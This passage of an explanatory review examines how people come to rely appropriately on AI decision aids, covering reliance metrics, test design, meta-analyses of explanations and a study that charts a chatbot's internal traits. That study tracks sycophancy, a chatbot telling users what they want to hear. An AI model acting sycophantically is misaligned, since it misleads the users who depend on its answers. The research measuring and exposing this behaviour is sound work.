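Researchers still disagree about what to count. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, most of them published between 2023 and 2025, and found three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies took the traditional view, which looks only at whether people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Ten took Schemmer and colleagues' view, and two took a "dominance" view, which asks whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The same decision can get very different labels:

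| First answer, AI's answer, final answer | Traditional | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

These differences can change the measured rates a lot. The user in the 100-case example has an over-reliance rate of 80% on the traditional view but 60% on Schemmer and colleagues' view, which leaves out the ten shared mistakes. Under-reliance is 7.5% on the first view and 30% on the second. Anyone comparing two studies therefore has to check which cases each one counted.

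The review also includes little evidence from people who would use such systems at work. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, seven simulated the AI, and nearly half set tasks unrelated to participants' expertise. Raees and Papangelis count seven positive results from the interventions, five negative ones and six with no explicit effect. The interventions with positive results include second opinions and steps that make people think first. The studies differed in their tasks and measures, so these counts can't show how well any kind of tool works, but they are a good reason to test each tool instead of assuming that it helps.

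### A test plan

A useful test needs a task on which people can sometimes do better than the system. Guo and colleagues found that an earlier study of fake hotel reviews did not meet this condition. The AI was right on 87% of the reviews and people on 51%, so even a perfect choice between the two would have been only slightly more accurate than always following the AI. A short pilot without the system would reveal this problem.

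The developer then assigns people at random to the tool or to one of three comparison groups. Everyone uses the same system on the same test cases.

| Part of the test | What to do | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | One group starts work without any introduction | The tool caused an improvement that came from getting used to the task |
| Card only | A second group reads a one-page summary of the system | Users need lessons, when one page would have done |
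| Practice of equal length | A third group practises with feedback but gets no rules | The rules helped, when the practice did |
| New cases | Test on cases that nobody saw in training | Users learned a pattern, when they only remembered answers |
| Cases no lesson covers | Include ordinary cases and near misses, and score them separately | The tool helped overall, when users applied its rules too widely |
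| Real users | Recruit people who do the job, with their usual tools and time limits | A tool that helps crowd workers will help professionals |
| Delayed test | Test again some weeks later, on more new cases | Users will remember what they knew straight after the lesson |
| Time cost | Record training time and time per decision | The tool is worth using, when the same time spent on checking would have gained more |
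| Sample size | Calculate it from the disagreements, not from all cases | The tool had no effect, when the test was too small to find one |

The practice group matters because practice alone can account for much of a tool's apparent benefit, as it may have in the traffic-light test of IntegrAI's lessons. Delayed tests seem rare, since Raees and Papangelis found that studies mostly measure one-off interactions. The delay should be about as long as real users would go without a refresher.

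It also helps to decide in advance what counts as success. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets a sensible standard for a tool meant to reduce under-reliance: it should do so without an equal rise in over-reliance, and decisions should become more accurate. Testers should ask people for their reasons after the task, not during it. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people think aloud as they judged the meals, eight preferred the photographs, although most people who had done the same task without talking preferred the lists. The researchers suspect that talking made people think harder about the AI's explanations.

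A study may need more participants than expected, because few decisions carry information about reliance. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people and AI disagreed on about a third of cases, and the AI was the one that was wrong in only 13% of all cases. In the 100-case example the figure is 10%, so someone who judges 30 cases makes about three decisions that count towards RSR. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in RSR from 0.40 to 0.60 at the 5% significance level, a test needs about 97 such decisions in each group. This takes about 33 people per group, or about 45 if each person's decisions are correlated at 0.2. Detecting a rise to 0.50 would take about 180 people per group with the same correlation, or more than 700 across all four groups. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review averaged 309 participants in total, so many of them could have missed an improvement of that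 size.

Including more of the system's errors in the test gives more information per person. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that their AI, normally right 86% of the time, was right on only half. But users who see that many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so team accuracy and trust ratings from such a test don't reflect normal use.

A hospital with 20 radiologists has too few for four groups. It could instead teach half of them about one failure pattern and half about another, then test everyone on both, much as Linja did with the rules for Tesla's driving system. Each radiologist serves as their own comparison, so differences in general skill don't distort the result. This design would show whether people had learned the lessons, but not whether the whole tool was worth the time.

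## How these tools compare with explainable AI

A hospital that wants its radiologists to rely on an AI system appropriately could teach them where it fails or buy a version that explains each reading. Researchers have run dozens of experiments on whether seeing why a system gave an answer helps users tell when to doubt it, with mostly disappointing results.

### What each kind of explanation can tell a user

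The most common kind of explanation marks the features of an input that influenced the answer. LIME, for example, makes many small changes to an input, such as deleting words from a review, and uses their effects to estimate how much each part mattered. A saliency map, or heat map, highlights the parts of an image that mattered. Other explanations present similar past cases, written reasons, or counterfactuals, which are small changes to the input that would have changed the answer. The table gives an example of each kind for the X-ray reader.

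| Explanation | What the clinician might see | What could raise doubt | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked features | A heat map of the areas that influenced the reading | The map highlights a label in the corner, not the bone | Whether a reading based on the right area is correct |
| Similar past cases | Four earlier scans that the system treats as alike | The scans look nothing like this one, or the patients had different diagnoses | Whether the likeness matters medically |
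| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would reverse the reading | A trivial change would reverse it | Whether the system draws the line in the right place |
| Written reasons | "A thin dark line crosses the bone" | The clinician can see no such line | Whether the stated reason had anything to do with the answer |

Each kind of explanation can expose a bad mistake, but a sensible-looking explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right. None of them shows how often the system is right on children's scans.

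### Whether explanations improve decisions

Early studies seemed to show that explanations helped, but in eight of them the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*). In the fake-review study mentioned earlier, the AI was right 87% of the time, while people with its help were right 75% of the time. Anything that persuaded people to follow this AI would have raised their accuracy, even if it didn't help them notice mistakes.

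Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group worked alone, and everyone else saw the AI's answer and confidence. Some also saw highlighted words in the reviews, or a short written argument for the AI's answer to a logic question.

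On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, people given an explanation did about 5% better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

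The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both possible answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their accuracy did not improve. Even so, 70% of participants on the beer task called the AI's assistance useful when a person had prepared these explanations, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

Bansal and colleagues had about 100 people in each group, so they could easily have missed a gain of less than two percentage points. Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, can detect smaller effects. They usually report Hedges' $g$, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread (standard deviation) of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is considered small and 0.5 medium.

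*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). This shortfall was not significantly different with AI explanations (0.25) than without them (0.21). Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both when the person was better alone ($g = 0.46$), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

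They compared experiments with explanations to experiments without, which may have differed in other ways too. Haag (2026) avoided this problem in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* by using only studies that randomly assigned people to see an AI's predictions either alone or with explanations. Among 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations ($g$ = 0.09). In the beer study, where individual scores had a standard deviation of five or six points, that would be about half a percentage point.

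Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies Haag rated least likely to be biased, the gain was 0.05 and not significant, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. The gain was 0.11 for marked features, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not significant. Haag measured only accuracy, which can stay the same even when reliance changes.

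A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is more favourable to explanations. It used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers about generative AI. People gained more from the AI, compared with working alone, when it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). *AutoAnalysis* calls this result exploratory because the analysis tested many features of the studies without correcting for the number of tests. The result also doesn't show that explanations helped people catch errors. In the X-ray example, an explanation that merely persuaded the clinician to follow the system on every scan would raise the total from 70 to 77. On average, people and generative AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.35$).

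Fluent written reasons may be especially persuasive. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not change meaningfully. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis, but it matches the results for the written arguments on the law-school questions.

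### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes a reason for these results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps people verify the AI's answer. In the paper's example, an AI says whether a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze. If the AI draws its route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. But a faulty route doesn't prove that no route exists, so the person would then still have to solve the maze.

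This can make even a mediocre AI useful. Suppose solving a maze alone takes time $T$, checking a route takes time $v$, and the AI is right with probability $a$. Someone who checks every route and solves only the mazes where the check fails needs an average of

$$v + (1-a)T,$$

which is less than $T$ whenever $v < aT$. If solving takes 180 seconds, checking takes 20 and the AI is right 60% of the time, the average is 92 seconds. The person saves about half the time and, if the checks catch every error, loses no accuracy.

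Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to check the answer.

| Could people check the answer? | Tasks | People with the AI beat both the person and the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| No | 24 | On 3 tasks, but the AI's answer and confidence had the same effect without an explanation |
| Yes | 5 | On all 5 |

The split may be less clean than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the studies after the results were known, and they acknowledge that checkability is a matter of degree. Still, their argument explains why marked features help so little with tasks like predicting reoffending, where even a perfect account of the AI's reasoning would not show whether the person will reoffend.

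People also have to think the check is worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five maze studies with 731 participants. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. The paper concludes that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, so an explanation can reduce over-reliance when it saves enough work. People are unlikely to read a long, technical explanation of an easy case.

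Users who know where a system tends to fail can focus their checking where it helps most. Suppose the X-ray system displayed an earlier scan of the same patient beside each reading, and this let the clinician catch 80% of wrong readings without rejecting any right ones. The clinician then reads the caught scans without the system and gets 70% of them right. Checking the 60 adult scans would add fewer than two correct readings to the system's 77, while checking the 40 children's scans would add about 11. A clinician who knew the pattern and checked only the children's scans would get about 88 right, three more than by reading those scans without the system. These rates are invented, but they show why the two approaches may work better together.

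### Showing a chatbot's internal state

Some explanations track how a system is behaving instead of justifying one answer. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) presents a chart that shows how a chatbot's traits, such as empathy and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), change during a conversation.

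The chart uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each of six traits, the researchers had the model answer questions with the trait and with its opposite, then subtracted one set's average activations from the other's. This gives a direction $v$ for the trait. If $a$ is the model's activation at the end of a user's message, just before it replies, the trait's score is

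$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

In the study, 246 people chatted with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for ten minutes and then rated it on the six traits. In a second conversation, some saw no chart, some saw a fixed chart calculated from the chatbot's instructions, and some saw a chart that changed after every message. People with either chart gave ratings closer to the model's average scores ($d = -0.36$, where $d$ is a measure similar to $g$). The changing chart worked better than the fixed one ($d = -0.32$). Only people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot.

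The study's main weakness is that the "right" ratings came from the same scores that the chart displayed, so participants could do well partly by reading the chart. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to combine changing scores over a whole conversation, but that shows only that they used the chart. One participant ignored it, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest empathy rating. The chatbot's internal empathy score was negative throughout, so the participant counted as badly calibrated. But the replies read as supportive, and someone who cares about how a chatbot treats them might trust the text over the score.

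The chart shows users that the chatbot has become more sycophantic, but not why. It is closer to a live behaviour description than to a technical explanation under the first section's test, which is based on what the user receives. The study did not measure whether users relied on the chatbot's answers more appropriately.

### Teaching how AI works in general

General lessons apply to many systems, so they don't go out of date with every update. The best sign that they can affect reliance is the 2022 study by Chiang and Yin from the first section, in which lessons about machine learning made lay people more discerning.

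Students can also learn by building a model. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox*, Pope and Tedre (2026) had first-year computing students in Finland train a tiny language model in a web browser. The students chose the training text, such as children's stories or Shakespeare, and watched the output change from random letters to more coherent text. Before and after the exercise, 162 of them explained why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text.

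The share of students who blamed the training data rose from 13% to 38%. Mentions of misconceptions, such as the idea that the model had failed to search the web properly, fell from 37 to 10. Pope and Tedre had no comparison group and did not test whether the students used chatbots differently.

An explanation of one system's overall logic falls between general education and an explanation of each output. In the two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts made predictions and could delegate each one to an AI. Those who first learned about the AI's general logic became better at judging their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. This favours technical explanations, since the four-question tutorial by He and colleagues did not reliably teach users their own error rate. It also suggests that explanations may be more useful when given as preparation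 than when shown beside every answer. Haag's meta-analysis does not resolve this question because it excluded studies that gave people explanations only after a task, to help them with the next one.

### Why most comparisons are indirect

In the fairest comparison, one group would learn where a system fails, another would see an explanation of each output, and both would get the same cases. The LIME group in the 2021 study of selected cases doesn't allow this comparison, because it differed from the other taught group in more than one way. Other experiments test what one kind of help adds to another. Bansal and colleagues added explanations to a confidence figure, and Buçinca and colleagues compared forcing steps with designs that showed a suggestion and its explanation at once.

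Raees and Papangelis report that one type of explanation, which they call deductive, had a positive influence on appropriate reliance, as did the forcing steps and second opinions mentioned earlier. They report no effect from marked features, similar examples or displays of the AI's uncertainty. Only one study appears in both the positive and no-effect groups, so the comparison is mostly between separate experiments.

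Such experiments can differ greatly even when the task looks the same. In studies of fake hotel reviews, people working alone are right little more than half the time. The AI's accuracy was about 87% in Lai and others' tests of highlighted words, 73% in Cabrera and colleagues' test of behaviour descriptions, and 50% in Schemmer and colleagues' study of reliance. Cabrera and colleagues also planted the errors in two easily described groups, which gave their descriptions an advantage they might not have with a real model.

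The size of the reported gains is also a poor guide to which approach works better. IntegrAI's lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations, but that is one result from groups of 50 people, and the same method produced no gain on exam questions. Haag's figure for explanations, 0.09 standard deviations, averages many studies, including failures. Tests of tutorials and rules are fewer and mostly come from the tools' makers, so the average gain from these tools might also shrink under stricter testing. A study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.09 standard deviations.

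### Choosing a tool

The best tool probably depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes this about AI support in general. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, which had 274 participants, found that the effects of marked features and examples varied with people's own performance and the complexity of the task.

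Developers can narrow the choice by asking whether users can recognise the cases where the system tends to fail, whether they can check an answer much faster than they could produce it, and how often they will use the system. A ten-minute lesson takes as long as 60 ten-second warnings, so it is a poor use of time for someone who will see only a dozen of the affected cases.

The table below combines these questions. It offers reasonable starting points based on the evidence so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

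| Do failures form patterns users can recognise? | Can users check answers quickly? | Users who return often | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Short lessons on the weak cases, with evidence for checking those answers | A warning on weak cases, with the evidence beside it |
| Yes | No | Rules with practice and near misses, and a default for all other cases | A warning that says what to do instead, such as asking a specialist |
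| No | Yes | Sources or other evidence with every answer, and practice in checking them | A verification button, mandatory when mistakes are costly |
| No | No | Confidence figures tested against real results, and a record of the user's own accuracy | A one-page card comparing the system's accuracy with people's, and a second opinion when mistakes are costly |
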